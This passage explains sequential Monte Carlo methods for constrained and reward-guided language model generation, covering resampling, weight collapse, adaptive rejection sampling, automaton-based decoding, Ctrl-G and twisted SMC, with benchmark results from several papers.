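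SMC only divides computation among particles according to prefix scores that come from elsewhere, so it does not look ahead by itself. With a mask and no other score, the only signal is L(s), which measures how hard it was to continue by one token. Lew and colleagues call this a form of hindsight. In their "The Fed says" example, a particle that has just been extended to end in "mortg" still has a normal weight. At the next step the mask leaves only very improbable tokens, the particle's weight drops sharply, and resampling probably replaces it with a copy of a particle that has a different continuation. If all the particles ended in "mortg", there would be no better one to copy.

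When a constraint can be scored only on complete texts, such as a tone measured by a whole-text classifier, all the weights stay equal until the last step. SMC then just draws N complete texts and picks one with probability proportional to its score. Much of the work in using SMC is therefore finding informative scores for prefixes, from a program or a learned twist.

The loop also works without a constraint. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses it to speed up generation. The method draws each particle's tokens from the proposal q and multiplies the particle's weight by p(v | s) / q(v | s) to correct toward p, the model the user wants to sample from.

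### Writing a constraint as a program

Lew and colleagues gave a general formulation of sequential Monte Carlo for language models in 2023. A task consists of a rule for extending the text at each step and a non-negative score for that step. The target is the distribution the rule alone would produce, multiplied by all the step scores and renormalized. Drawing from the base model and scoring each step 1 or 0 gives the same target as drawing from the masked model and scoring each step L(s). Using the masked model with a score of 1 would bring back the bias of masking.

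This covers tasks that people don't usually call filtering. To fill in a template, each step samples tokens for a blank and appends the next fixed fragment. The score is the base model's probability of that fragment given the text before it, so fillings that make the fragment more likely get more weight. In what the paper calls prompt intersection, the continuation has to be probable after several prompts. The rule can draw each token using one prompt and score it using the others.

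Their library, LLaMPPL, lets users write such tasks as short Python programs. The user defines a single step with commands that sample a token, require that a condition holds, or score a given token. The library then computes the weights and runs SMC.

The library also saves computation when particles share text, which happens often because resampling makes copies. It stores the base model's internal activations in a tree with one branch for each distinct continuation, so copies of a prefix need no new computation until they diverge. Lew and colleagues say the total computation is close to that of beam search.

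To keep the particles distinct, they replaced ordinary resampling with a scheme that extends several clones of each particle and then cuts the set back to N without choosing any clone twice. Loula and colleagues later compared the two methods on text-to-SQL. The cloning scheme scored 60.7% with five particles and three clones of each, and ordinary resampling scored 62.0% with ten particles. The confidence intervals overlap, so the cloning scheme showed no advantage on this task.

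### Four tasks, seven methods

The 2023 paper demonstrated the idea with examples. Loula and colleagues measured how much each ingredient adds, using a grammar as the mask and slower checks as prefix scores. They ran ten particles on four tasks:

- Goal inference: the model reads a description of a block-stacking problem and writes its goal in a planning language. The check simulates a plan and tests whether the result agrees with the goal written so far.
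- Molecules: the model sees 20 molecules in a text notation and writes another. The check validates the unfinished notation, and the result gets a drug-likeness score from 0 to 1.
- Data science: the model writes Python, and the check runs the complete statements and looks for errors. There is no grammar, because the model already writes valid Python.
- Text-to-SQL: the check tests whether each column belongs to one of the tables in the query. The grammar ensures only that the column exists somewhere in the database.

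The base model was a Llama with 70 billion parameters for data science and 8 billion for the other tasks. The scores below are averages over the particles, using importance weights where the method has them. One good particle out of ten therefore gives a high score only if it has most of the weight.

| Method | Goal inference | Molecules | Data science | Text-to-SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
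| Masking | 0.086 | 0.189 | – | 0.559 |
| Masking, weight correction | 0.083 | 0.228 | – | 0.597 |
| Masking, weight correction, resampling | 0.401 | 0.205 | – | 0.596 |
| Masking, check | 0.289 | 0.392 | – | 0.581 |
| Masking, check, weight correction | 0.257 | 0.404 | 0.346 | 0.618 |
| Full SMC (all four) | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

The grammar alone adds between 0.02 and 0.06. The checks add 0.20 for goal inference and for molecules when the program applies them to finished masked texts, and 0.13 for data science, but only 0.02 for SQL. Weight correction adds about 0.04 for SQL with or without the check, and 0.04 for molecules without the check. It makes no significant difference in the other cases.

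Resampling, added last, contributes 0.16 for goal inference, 0.17 for molecules, 0.06 for data science and nothing for SQL. This pattern makes sense because resampling helps when a check can distinguish good prefixes from bad ones long before the end, and the SQL check makes little difference even on finished queries.

The goal-inference score for resampling without the check is harder to explain. Resampling raises the score from 0.083 to 0.401, although both versions target the same distribution and their scores should agree given enough particles. But the gap widens between 5 and 50 particles, with the score falling from 0.106 to 0.069 without resampling and rising from 0.310 to 0.595 with it. Perhaps importance sampling was still far from the target at 50 particles, which can happen when almost none of the masked texts should get much weight. But with a 1-billion-parameter model the two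 scores are close (0.037 and 0.052), and for molecules resampling without the check didn't help. So this one large gain is weak evidence that resampling helps without an informative score.

With the checks in place, SMC was far more efficient with particles than importance sampling. Loula and colleagues repeated the experiment with 8-billion-parameter models on all four tasks. Five SMC particles scored 0.552 on molecules, compared with 0.389 for fifty particles without resampling. On data science and SQL, five particles did about as well as fifty. Only goal inference improved substantially with more particles, from 0.319 with five to 0.611 with fifty.

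SMC with a small model sometimes beat a much larger model without it. On data science, the 8-billion-parameter model with SMC scored 0.285, while the 70-billion-parameter model without steering scored 0.213. Using ten particles means generating ten texts, so the two used roughly similar amounts of computation, and the result is better evidence of higher quality than of saved computation. On SQL, however, SMC with the 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.348, while masking with the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.559.

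Apart from generating the particles, running the checks takes the most time. The checks took an average of 11 milliseconds per token for goal inference, 0.3 for molecules, 7 for data science and 31 for SQL. Resampling takes negligible time. Many checks need to run only at the end of a statement or clause, and they usually run on CPUs instead of expensive GPUs.

A caveat to the data science result is that the check runs the unfinished code on the same test cases that grade the final program. It looks only for crashes, not for correct answers, but a user without test cases would have to write some to get the same benefit.

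### Steering with rewards instead of rules

*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, April 2026) uses SMC to search for correct answers, with rewards in place of constraints. It steers 7-billion-parameter models without any additional training. On mathematics and science questions, the rewards come from existing process reward models, which score the steps of an unfinished solution. On programming problems, they come from unit tests and a syntax check. The method extends 16 particles in blocks of 512 tokens, or 64 for code, and after each block it computes rewards and may resample.

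Their target differs from the one above in two ways. It starts from the base model at a temperature of 0.25, which strongly favors probable tokens. It also multiplies the rewards a text collects along the way, whereas the intermediate scores cancel in Loula and colleagues' method. A solution must therefore score well throughout to get a high weight, and changing how often the program scores it changes the target as well as the search.

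The full method adds rollouts, but only for low-reward particles that resampling has just duplicated. For each of these, the method generates an alternative last block and samples two continuations from each version, old and new. It then keeps one version at random, with odds that depend on the estimated future rewards and the base model's probabilities. This is a Metropolis–Hastings step, a standard way to revise a sample without changing the distribution it comes from. But this step uses a slightly different target distribution from the rest of the algorithm and applies only to selected particles, so the final texts are not guaranteed to follow either target, which matters little if the aim is one correct answer.

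The table shows the share of problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved in competition mathematics (MATH500), graduate-level science (GPQA) and programming (HumanEval):

| | MATH500 | GPQA | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.498 | 0.278 | 0.329 |
| Low temperature only | 0.628 | 0.303 | 0.524 |
| Best-of-N | 0.650 | 0.282 | 0.609 |
| SMC, prefix rewards only | 0.710 | 0.323 | 0.787 |
| SMC with rollouts | 0.790 | 0.384 | 0.878 |

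Lowering the temperature accounts for a good part of the gain over the base model. SMC with prefix rewards adds 0.08 on mathematics, and the rollouts add another 0.08. Fine-tuning the same model with reinforcement learning on mathematics gave 0.740. With the mathematics-specialized Qwen model, SMC with rollouts scored about the same as reinforcement learning (0.782 and 0.785).

The programming scores need more care because unit tests both steer the search and grade the result, which gives a large advantage to methods that can try their code on the tests. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues also compared methods at different token budgets on 82 of the programming problems. Best-of-N leveled off at about 0.73, but it ranked programs by the base model's probability instead of running them. The comparison omits the obvious baseline of drawing many programs and returning one that passes the tests.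 Better evidence that rollouts help comes from SMC with prefix rewards, which did use the tests and also leveled off at 0.73, while the version with rollouts reached 0.94 at about 144,000 tokens per problem.

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare SMC with best-of-N more fairly in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, using the same reward model to select the final answer in both methods. They ran each method 100 times on every MATH500 problem, with 32 samples or particles. SMC had a higher average accuracy and was at least as accurate as best-of-N on the vast majority of problems, so the higher average did not come from doing very well on some problems and badly on others.

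### Weight collapse and lost diversity

The most common failure is weight collapse, when one or two particles take nearly all the weight, often because the prefix scores are overconfident. In *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared a process reward model's scores for the first 1,000 tokens of mathematical solutions with how often the base model went on to reach the right answer. The scores were consistently too high, and they differed strongly between particles before anyone could know which solution would succeed. SMC then copied the few prefixes that scored highest early on and dropped others that might have worked. Runs with a low effective sample size solved fewer problems, so a sharp early drop in effective sample size is a useful warning.

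Resampling evens out the weights but reduces diversity. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) describes two effects. First, resampling randomly deletes low-weight particles, including some that would have turned out well. In the two-token example, each A particle should get 10 × 0.1/2.6, or about 0.38 copies. A common scheme randomly rounds this to 0 or 1, which deletes the particle 62% of the time. Second, the surviving copies share their text. The two B particles become about seven, but these contain only two distinct prefixes, and the number of separate lines of descent can never grow.

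This is why programs wait for a low effective sample size before they resample. Resampling ten equally weighted particles at every token would have no benefit, and all ten would descend from a single one within 20 tokens on average. The effective sample size doesn't measure this loss of diversity. It returns to N after every resampling, even if all N particles are copies of one prefix, so it helps to also log the number of distinct ancestors.

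One remedy is to resample less aggressively, for example by drawing copies in proportion to the square root of the weights. Low-weight particles then survive more often. Each copy keeps a weight proportional to the square root of its particle's old weight, so the target distribution stays the same.

Giannone and colleagues flatten the resampling probabilities only during the first half of a run, and only when the effective sample size is at most N/2. The lower the effective sample size, the more they flatten them. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 19.8% to 25.1%, averaged over runs with 2 to 32 particles. On the 2024 competition it made little difference (21.6% and 21.0%). Each competition has only 30 problems, so each problem accounts for 3.3 percentage points.

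The paper's tables suggest that the method helps more with large particle budgets, although the paper names small budgets as the method's strength. The tables include averages weighted toward large budgets and others weighted toward small ones. In all eight combinations of model and competition, the improvement over ordinary SMC is greater in the large-budget average, and in four of them the method does worse than ordinary SMC in the small-budget average. This is plausible, since two or four particles offer little diversity to preserve. The paper also says that flattening can't correct a reward model that is consistently wrong.

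Comparing prefixes at different stages causes another kind of error. Suppose finishing a line of code typically halves a particle's weight, because the check tends to find problems there. A particle that has just finished its line then has half the weight of an equally promising one that is two tokens behind, so resampling favors the one that has not been checked. A sign of this error is that the particles furthest behind tend to survive resampling. Loula and colleagues avoid it in the data science task by extending every particle to the end of its current line before comparing weights.

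### How many particles

The number of particles that importance sampling needs for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the proposal. In the two-token example, the divergence of the target from the masked proposal is 0.57, which corresponds to e^0.57, or fewer than 2, particles. If a text consists of ten independent choices like this one, the divergences add up to 5.7 and importance sampling needs about 290 particles, rising to about 80,000 for twenty choices. This growth is the main reason to start using the weights before the end of a long text.

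Resampling after each choice avoids the multiplication, provided that the prefix scores are good. Golowich and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between SMC's output and the target is at most

H · √(C (D + 1) / N),

where H is the number of steps and C is the largest factor by which one step can raise the expected future potential. D measures how far the prefix scores are from Φ\* and is 0 if they are perfect. If C and D stay the same, a text twice as long needs four times as many particles, which is much better than exponential growth. As a practical guide, the bound is very pessimistic. With 100 steps, a C of 2 and perfect scores, it takes two million particles to guarantee a distance of 0.1, whereas the experiments above got useful results from 5 to 50.

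The growth can become exponential again if errors in the scores accumulate. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) considers scores that are inconsistent by up to a factor of 1 + ε from one step to the next. In the worst case, any sampler needs computation that grows like (1 + ε)^(2T/3), where T is the number of steps. Over 1,000 steps, that is a factor of about 760 for ε = 0.01 and about 10¹⁴ for ε = 0.05. Scoring whole lines or paragraphs reduces the number of steps, so it can help even when each score is no more accurate.

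Accurate sampling and correct answers can also require different scores. When Golowich and colleagues tested SMC on a task with a known target distribution, scores closer to Φ\* gave lower sampling error, as the theory predicts. On ten MATH500 problems, they made the reward model's scores sharper or flatter and often found higher accuracy with scores further from Φ\*. They suspect that sharper scores remove more wrong solutions but also lose some correct ones. That loss is acceptable if the user needs only one right answer rather than the base model's full range of valid texts.

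Golowich and colleagues show that even with perfect scores, SMC with the base model as its proposal can require a number of particles that grows with the square root of the text's length. It needs many particles because the base model proposes tokens without regard to the scores. A better proposal can take the scores into account, and a single particle would be enough if it followed the exact next-token rule.

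## Hard constraints: choosing what the sampler proposes

Some constraints have an exact checker, such as a parser, a schema validator or a short program that determines whether a text is valid. The remaining choice is the proposal distribution, from which SMC draws each particle's next token. Drawing from the base model wastes particles on tokens that immediately violate the constraint. Masking avoids those tokens, but it requires checking the whole vocabulary at every step and can still lead to a dead end.

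### Drawing first and checking afterwards

For regular expressions and programming-language grammars, software can prepare most of the mask in advance. For an arbitrary checker, masking can mean running it more than 100,000 times per token. Loula and colleagues avoided this by splitting each constraint into a fast part for the mask and a slow part that only scored prefixes. Adaptive weighted rejection sampling (AWRS), which Lipkin and colleagues developed, lets a slow checker take part in the proposal itself. At each step:

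1. Draw a token from the base model and check it. If it fails, remove it, rescale the remaining probabilities and draw again until a token passes. This token extends the particle.
2. Keep drawing, still without the rejected tokens, until a token passes again. This second token, which may be the same as the first, serves only to estimate the weight.
3. Multiply the particle's weight by (1 − r)/(n + 1), where r is the total base-model probability of the tokens rejected in the first round and n is the number rejected in both rounds.

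Removing failed tokens doesn't change the relative probabilities of the allowed ones, so the first round draws from the same distribution as masking. The second round is needed to estimate L(s), the total probability of the allowed tokens. SMC uses L(s) to correct for masking, but AWRS can't compute it exactly because it doesn't check most of the allowed tokens. SMC remains valid if an unbiased estimate replaces L(s).

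In the two-token example, the allowed tokens after A have a total probability of 0.1. Suppose the other 0.9 belongs to a single forbidden token. There are three possible outcomes:

| | Probability | Checks | Estimate of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rounds succeed immediately | 1% | 2 | 1 |
| Only the second round draws the forbidden token | 9% | 3 | 0.5 |
| The first round draws the forbidden token | 90% | 3 | 0.05 |

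The average estimate is 0.01 + 0.045 + 0.045 = 0.1, which is correct. Redrawing without removing anything, and using one divided by the number of draws until the first success as the estimate, would be simpler, but that estimate would average 0.26 here and give too much weight to prefixes that are hard to continue.

A single AWRS estimate is noisy, however. In this example it is usually half the true value and occasionally five or ten times too high. Lipkin and colleagues found one extra round sufficient in practice, but the exact mask is better when it takes little compute to find, because it gives L(s) without noise.

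### How many checks it takes

A forbidden token x is drawn in the first round with probability p(x)/(p(x) + L), the chance of drawing it before any allowed token. A forbidden token is therefore likely to be checked only if it is at least about as probable as all the allowed tokens together. In the example, AWRS needs 2.99 checks on average, whereas redrawing without removing rejected tokens would need 20 for two successes. On a pattern-matching task, AWRS typically checked two or three tokens per step, close to the minimum of two. A model that already tends to follow the constraint needs fewer checks, so better base models make the method faster.

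AWRS becomes slow when the allowed tokens are very improbable and the forbidden probability is spread over many tokens. If 1,000 forbidden tokens have about 0.1% each and the allowed tokens total 0.1%, it needs about 750 checks. In the worst case, it checks every forbidden token. Lipkin and colleagues suggest stopping once the rejected tokens exceed a chosen share of the probability. Some particles then get a weight of zero. SMC would probably have dropped them anyway, but the sampler is no longer exact.

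The adaptive method was compared directly with full masking only on the pattern-matching task, because masking was too slow on the others. Using only the first round, the adaptive method took 0.13 seconds per text, while masking took 6.91 seconds, about 50 times as long. Accuracy was 99.3% for the adaptive method and 97.8% for masking. The confidence intervals overlap, as expected, because both methods sample from the same distribution.

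The next table gives accuracy and seconds per example for Llama 3.1 8B models on five tasks. For molecules, "accuracy" is the drug-likeness score. "Filtering" draws ten complete texts and discards the invalid ones. The SMC column with base-model proposals uses ten particles, and the one with AWRS uses five.

| | Base model | First round only | Filtering | SMC, base-model proposals | SMC, AWRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
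| Text-to-SQL | 0.530 (0.8 s) | 0.569 (1.1 s) | 0.600 (2.8 s) | 0.596 (2.9 s) | 0.608 (5.3 s) |
| JSON | 0.683 (2.4 s) | 0.781 (3.8 s) | 0.845 (6.2 s) | 0.866 (6.3 s) | 0.903 (10.5 s) |
| Goal inference | 0.032 (1.1 s) | 0.180 (0.8 s) | 0.205 (4.6 s) | 0.479 (3.2 s) | 0.528 (2.6 s) |
| Molecules | 0.150 (0.5 s) | 0.568 (0.6 s) | 0.539 (2.0 s) | 0.549 (2.0 s) | 0.568 (1.5 s) |
| Pattern matching | 0.570 (0.1 s) | 0.993 (0.1 s) | 0.781 (0.3 s) | 0.796 (0.2 s) | 0.990 (0.4 s) |

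For SQL, filtering is good enough. AWRS takes nearly twice as long, and the difference in results is well within the confidence intervals. For molecules and patterns, a single text from the first round does as well as five weighted particles. Lipkin and colleagues attribute this to the checkers, which reject a prefix as soon as it has no valid completion. The pattern score also measures only whether the text matches, so it can't detect bias in the choice among matching texts. SMC with AWRS is most useful for JSON and for goal inference, where it nearly triples the accuracy of the first round alone.

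AWRS still proposes what masking would propose, including dead ends such as "mortg" in the five-letter example.

### Dead ends from the token budget

A checker that recognizes every prefix with no valid completion can still let a text reach the token limit before it is valid, as with the unclosed JSON braces described earlier. Dang and colleagues prevent this with globally constrained decoding (GCD), which allows a token only if the text can still become valid within the limit.

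GCD first compiles the constraint into a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them after each token. For a text that must contain the phrase "gets cold", three states are enough. The automaton starts in state A, moves to B after "gets", and moves from B to C if the next token is "cold". From B, a second "gets" keeps it in B, and any other token sends it back to A. It never leaves C, and a text is valid if the automaton ends in C.

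Before generation starts, the program works backward from the last position and records, for every state and number of remaining tokens, whether the text can still end in an accepting state. Reaching an accepting state takes at least two tokens from A and at least one from B. At each step, the program masks any token that leads to a state from which the text can't finish in time.

On a function-calling benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B had to write calls in JSON that matched a given specification. SMC with ordinary masking satisfied the constraint 95.3% of the time with four particles and only 95.4% with 16, while GCD satisfied it every time. GCD added negligible time, taking 1.10 times as long as generation without constraints, compared with 1.08 times for ordinary masking.

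The guarantee covers only whether the text finishes. In the "gets cold" example, GCD does nothing until two tokens remain, then forces the phrase onto whatever the model has written. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) shows this effect in sentences that had to end in "in the park". Guidance, a tool that only rules out impossible tokens, produced "an heavily secured.in the park". To lead up to the phrase naturally, the sampler must also account for how probable a valid ending is.

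### A simpler model that can compute the future

Zhang and colleagues' method, Ctrl-G, trains a hidden Markov model on texts sampled from the base model and uses it in place of the base model to compute this probability. At each position, the hidden Markov model is in one of h hidden states, and that state alone determines the probabilities of the token and of the next hidden state. As with n-gram models, this makes the sum over all completions manageable.

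Let a(z, s, k) be the probability that a text ends in an accepting state when the hidden state is z, the automaton state is s and k tokens remain. It is 1 or 0 when k = 0, depending on whether s is accepting. For larger k,

a(z, s, k) = Σ P(z′ | z) · P(v | z′) · a(z′, s′, k − 1), summed over hidden states z′ and tokens v,

where s′ is the automaton state that v leads to. For each candidate token, Ctrl-G averages these values over the hidden states, weighted by their probability given the lengthened prefix. It multiplies the result into the base model's probability, exactly as the exact rule does with Φ\*. For n tokens and an automaton with m transitions, the extra computation grows as n·m·h².

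Suppose the text must contain the word "snow", and the stand-in has a single hidden state that gives "snow" a probability of 5% at every position. If "snow" comes next, the constraint is met. If another word comes next and k tokens remain after it, the probability of meeting the constraint is 1 − 0.95^k. The look-ahead therefore favors "snow" over other words by a factor of 1.6 when k is 20, 4.4 when k is 5 and 20 when k is 1. When k is 0, only "snow" is possible. This preference grows gradually, whereas a mask has no effect until the last token. With thousands of hidden states, the probability of "snow" also depends on context, so it can be higher after "a road covered in".

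The stand-in is a learned model, and its estimates can be wrong in the same ways as a guide's. But it learns to imitate the base model, not to predict a constraint, so one stand-in serves every constraint that an automaton can express, while GeDi and FUDGE need new training for each. In practice the stand-in has to suit the kind of text. For story writing, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on stories before sampling from it, and Dang and colleagues trained a separate stand-in for SQL.

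### What Ctrl-G achieved

In the CommonGen benchmark, a model must write a sentence containing three to five given words, in any inflection. Ctrl-G with GPT-2 Large included all the words every time, while FUDGE did so 47% of the time. Ctrl-G also matched human reference sentences more closely (BLEU 34.4, compared with 24.6), and it still included every word when the list grew to nine.

Zhang and colleagues then used TULU2, a 7-billion-parameter model, to continue stories or fill gaps in them, with required phrases, a required word count or both. The stand-in had 32,768 hidden states and about 2 billion parameters. Ctrl-G met the constraints every time, while GPT-4 met them in 57% of continuations and 36% of insertions. Human raters, who didn't know the constraints, gave GPT-4's continuations higher average quality scores (4.40 out of 5, compared with 4.08) but preferred Ctrl-G's insertions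 (3.67, compared with 3.44). For insertions, TULU2 saw only the text before the gap. The text after the gap was part of the constraint, so only the stand-in could steer the story toward it.

Ctrl-G multiplies the estimate directly into the next-token probabilities. Every text is valid, but any error in the stand-in skews which valid texts appear.

### The same look-ahead inside SMC

Dang and colleagues use the stand-in as an SMC proposal, so the importance weights can correct its errors. Their probabilistic version of GCD, P-GCD, draws token v after prefix s in proportion to

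p(v | s)^w · p_H(v | s, C)^(1 − w),

where p_H(v | s, C) is the stand-in's own next-token probability given that the constraint C will hold, and w is a setting to tune. P-GCD can also use the stand-in's estimate that C will hold to score prefixes for resampling. On CommonGen, with GPT-2 Large, doing both gave BLEU scores well above those of ordinary masking.

The table compares accuracy in percent for function calls in JSON (1,000 examples) and text-to-SQL (500 examples), all with SMC:

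| Particles | Function calls, masking | Function calls, P-GCD | SQL, masking | SQL, GCD | SQL, P-GCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4 | 66.5 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 56.2 |
| 4 | 69.3 | 70.5 | 65.4 | 66.8 | 67.9 |
| 8 | 69.7 | 71.5 | 67.2 | 69.0 | 69.1 |
| 16 | 69.7 | 71.6 | – | – | – |

The differences are small. With eight particles, P-GCD's lead over masking on SQL is about ten queries. GCD gets nearly all of that lead without any stand-in, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from finishing on time. With one particle, P-GCD is the worst of the three on SQL, because a particle's weight can't correct a poor proposal when there are no other particles to compare it with.

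P-GCD is also much slower. It took 3.1 times as long as unconstrained generation when the stand-in had 1,024 hidden states, and 10.2 times as long with the 16,384 used for function calls in the table. The smaller stand-in reached 70.2% on function calls with four particles. If time grows in proportion to the number of particles, masking could run 11 or 12 particles in the time this takes and reach about 69.7%. For structured output like this, it makes sense to try GCD first and add the stand-in only if that isn't enough. Training the stand-in takes little compute, about two GPU-hours to sample 2 million texts and up to three more to fit it.

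Both versions are unusable if the automaton is too large. Ctrl-G needs a deterministic automaton, which is in exactly one state at a time. Dang and colleagues also support nondeterministic automata, which can be in several states at once and are often far smaller. Their SQL grammar needed about 32,000 states in nondeterministic form, and the computer ran out of memory while building the deterministic one. With a nondeterministic automaton, however, the stand-in's calculation in P-GCD counts a text once for every accepting path, so texts with several such paths come up too often in the proposal, and SMC has to correct for this as well. For constraints on tone or factual accuracy, nobody knows how to write an automaton of practical size.

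An automaton without a stand-in measures how much of the constraint is left to satisfy, but not how likely the text is to satisfy it. *LatticeBridge* (Alpay and Kilictas, 2026) tested a proposal of this kind with a small recurrent language model and 96 particles. The proposal favors tokens that bring the text closer to containing all the required phrases, and tokens that could start a phrase from the source data. On CommonGen, 75.8% of the texts contained every required phrase, whereas the best of 16 ordinary samples never did. On biographies written from Wikipedia infoboxes, the method raised the share of required phrases that appeared from 8% to 21%, but only 2.3% of the texts contained all of them.

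### Sentence structure

For some constraints, an easily computed hint about the next word makes a good proposal. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a grammatical tree with blanks for the words. One tree requires "there", a verb, an adverb, an article and a noun, as in "There is always a chance". GPT-4 answered with "There is clearly a big problem", which has an extra adjective.

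The checker here is a neural parser, so the potential is the probability that the sentence has the requested tree. A second version of the parser, which uses only the words so far, scores the prefixes. Xefteri and colleagues compared using the base model as the proposal with using a proposal that multiplies the base model's probability for the next word by the probability of that word given its own part of speech and the part of speech that follows. The second probability was estimated from the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed English sentences.

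An F1 score from 0 to 100 measures how well the phrases in the generated sentence match those in the requested tree. GPT-2 Large scored 12.3 without steering and 28.3 with SMC and 20 particles drawn from the base model. With the part-of-speech proposal and six particles, it scored 93.7. Llama 3 8B rose from 35.3 to about 93. GPT-4 scored 53.3 with five examples in its prompt, and only 70.2 when the prompt contained a sentence with exactly the right structure.

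With the part-of-speech proposal, the score was already 83 at the smallest number of particles tested and leveled off just below 95. Most of the gain therefore comes from the proposal. Hardly any ordinary sentence has the requested tree, so 20 particles from the base model are far too few.

The proposal also limits what SMC can produce. If the part-of-speech table gives a word zero probability, SMC can't generate it with any number of particles, even if the target distribution favors it. The outputs were less varied than with the base model as the proposal, and those from GPT-2 Large were often repetitive. The number of words is also fixed, so after a poor word choice, a sentence may end before it makes sense. Mixing in a small share of the base model's distribution would remove the zeros, though the sampler would still rarely propose words missing from the table.

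### Grammar for language learners

*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* uses the base model as its proposal and relies on prefix scores to steer it toward the constraint. The task is to write a tutor's next line in a conversation so that it contains a construction the student is learning, such as "enjoy" followed by an "-ing" verb. While the model is writing, a simple text search raises a particle's score once a cue such as "enjoy" appears. A full grammatical analysis then checks the finished line.

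With detailed prompts and eight particles, the share of lines containing the construction rose from 58% to 98% for Qwen 2 0.5B, a model small enough to run on a phone. The best earlier result was 96%, from a model 140 times larger. A language model judged whether each line contained the construction.

Drawing eight complete lines and rejecting those that failed the check scored 82%. Some of the gap between 82% and 98% comes from the scoring. With one particle and one draw, the two methods generate text in the same way, yet they scored 58% and 36% respectively. The rejection method is scored as a failure whenever its strict checker finds no valid line, even if the judge would have accepted one.

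In a harder test, Llama 3.1 8B had to use up to six requested constructions in one line. GPT-5.4 wrote the 29 checking programs, and people revised eight of them. The table gives the percentage of requested constructions that appeared. The first four rows use texts from a 2025 study by Glandorf and colleagues, scored by the same judge.

| | One construction | Six constructions | Average, all tests |
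|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 70.6 | 42.0 | 53.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 76.0 | 44.7 | 56.2 |
| FUDGE | 81.6 | 65.3 | 69.1 |
| Fine-tuning and FUDGE | 86.5 | 59.5 | 68.5 |
| SMC, 4 particles | 79.8 | 60.3 | 67.5 |
| SMC, 8 particles | 82.5 | 66.7 | 71.6 |
| SMC, 32 particles | 86.6 | 68.2 | 78.1 |

SMC needed about eight particles to overtake FUDGE, which generates a single text but requires a trained classifier for each construction. In automatic quality ratings out of 5, SMC with 32 particles scored higher than FUDGE for grammatical correctness (4.50 vs. 2.80) but lower for relevance (4.02 vs. 4.87) and richness of content (3.03 vs. 4.27). In a small human evaluation of this test, accuracy rose with the number of particles, but appropriateness ratings did not.

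The approach scales easily to new constraints, since GPT-5.4 wrote usable checkers for 1,218 of the 1,222 constructions in a teaching syllabus. With 16 particles, Llama 3.1 8B produced the target construction 72% to 89% of the time at the proficiency levels with clearly reported figures. GPT-5.4 did better when just asked for the construction, so the main reason to use SMC here is to run a small model locally. Speed limits the number of particles. With 32, Llama 3.1 8B wrote only 60 words per minute, while learners read 70 to 90.

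The paper leaves AWRS to future work, but AWRS would do little for constructions like these. Almost any unfinished line could still include "enjoy swimming" later, so the checker would have nothing to reject until the model tried to end the line. The paper also tested a restriction to about 3,400 words that beginners know, which lowered Qwen 2 0.5B's success rate with four particles from 95% to 85%. AWRS fits that restriction much better, because the checker can reject an unknown word as soon as it appears.

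## Combining the two: learned guides inside a sampler that corrects them

A learned guide can predict whether a text will satisfy a constraint such as tone, which neither a mask nor an automaton can enforce. But when the guide steers the model directly, its errors skew the output. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) put a learned guide inside SMC so that importance weights correct for its errors. They call the method twisted SMC and the guide a twist function, or twist.

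### How the twist enters the sampler

A twist ψ gives each prefix a positive score. The ideal twist is the expected future potential Φ\*, or any constant multiple of it, and a learned twist approximates this. The sampler uses the twist first to propose tokens:

q(v | s) = p(v | s) ψ(sv) / Σ p(u | s) ψ(su), summed over all tokens u.

This is FUDGE's decoding rule without the shortlist. The sampler then multiplies the particle's weight by

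Σ p(u | s) ψ(su) / ψ(s),

which is the average score one token later divided by the current score. The factor is 1 wherever the twist is consistent in the sense described earlier, so the weights change only where its scores contradict each other. The factor also doesn't depend on which token the sampler draws. A program can therefore resample before drawing, which gives copies of the same prefix a chance to continue differently.

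When a text x ends, the sampler multiplies its particle's weight by a final factor, Φ(x)/ψ(x), which replaces the twist's score with the true potential. As with other prefix scores in SMC, the intermediate scores cancel, so a poor twist increases the variance of the weights but doesn't change the target distribution. The true potential, often a separate classifier, has to run only once per particle.

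The twist must score the whole vocabulary at every step. In two of their four main experiments, Zhao and colleagues did this with a three-layer network on top of the base model's internal activations, which adds little time to a forward pass. A single linear layer was too weak. In the other two, they used a separate transformer, which roughly doubled the time of a forward pass.

Twists also work with diffusion models, which refine a whole sequence over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) defines the ideal twist for masked diffusion models in the same way, as the expected final weight if the model continues without steering. In *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026), a small twist network took less than 5% of the base model's running time.

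### The two-token example with a wrong guide

Suppose a guide predicts a 0.3 chance of success after A and 0.7 after B, when the true values are 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying the predictions by the base probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, gives 0.24 and 0.14. If the guide is used to pick the first token and a mask removes the violating second tokens, every text is valid, but 63% of them start with A when only 31% should.

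Now use the same guide as a twist. After the second token, each particle's weight is the true probability of success, which the mask reveals, divided by the guide's prediction. With 19 particles, the expected numbers are whole:

| | Starts with A | Starts with B |
|---|---|---|
| Particles | 12 | 7 |
| Weight of each | 0.1/0.3 = 0.33 | 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 |
| Total weight | 4 | 9 |
| Share of the total | 31% | 69% |

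The weights recover the correct 31%. The effective sample size is 13.1, or 69% of the particles, compared with 40% for plain masking. Even this inaccurate guide is useful, because it moves the proposal toward the target distribution and the weights correct the remaining error.

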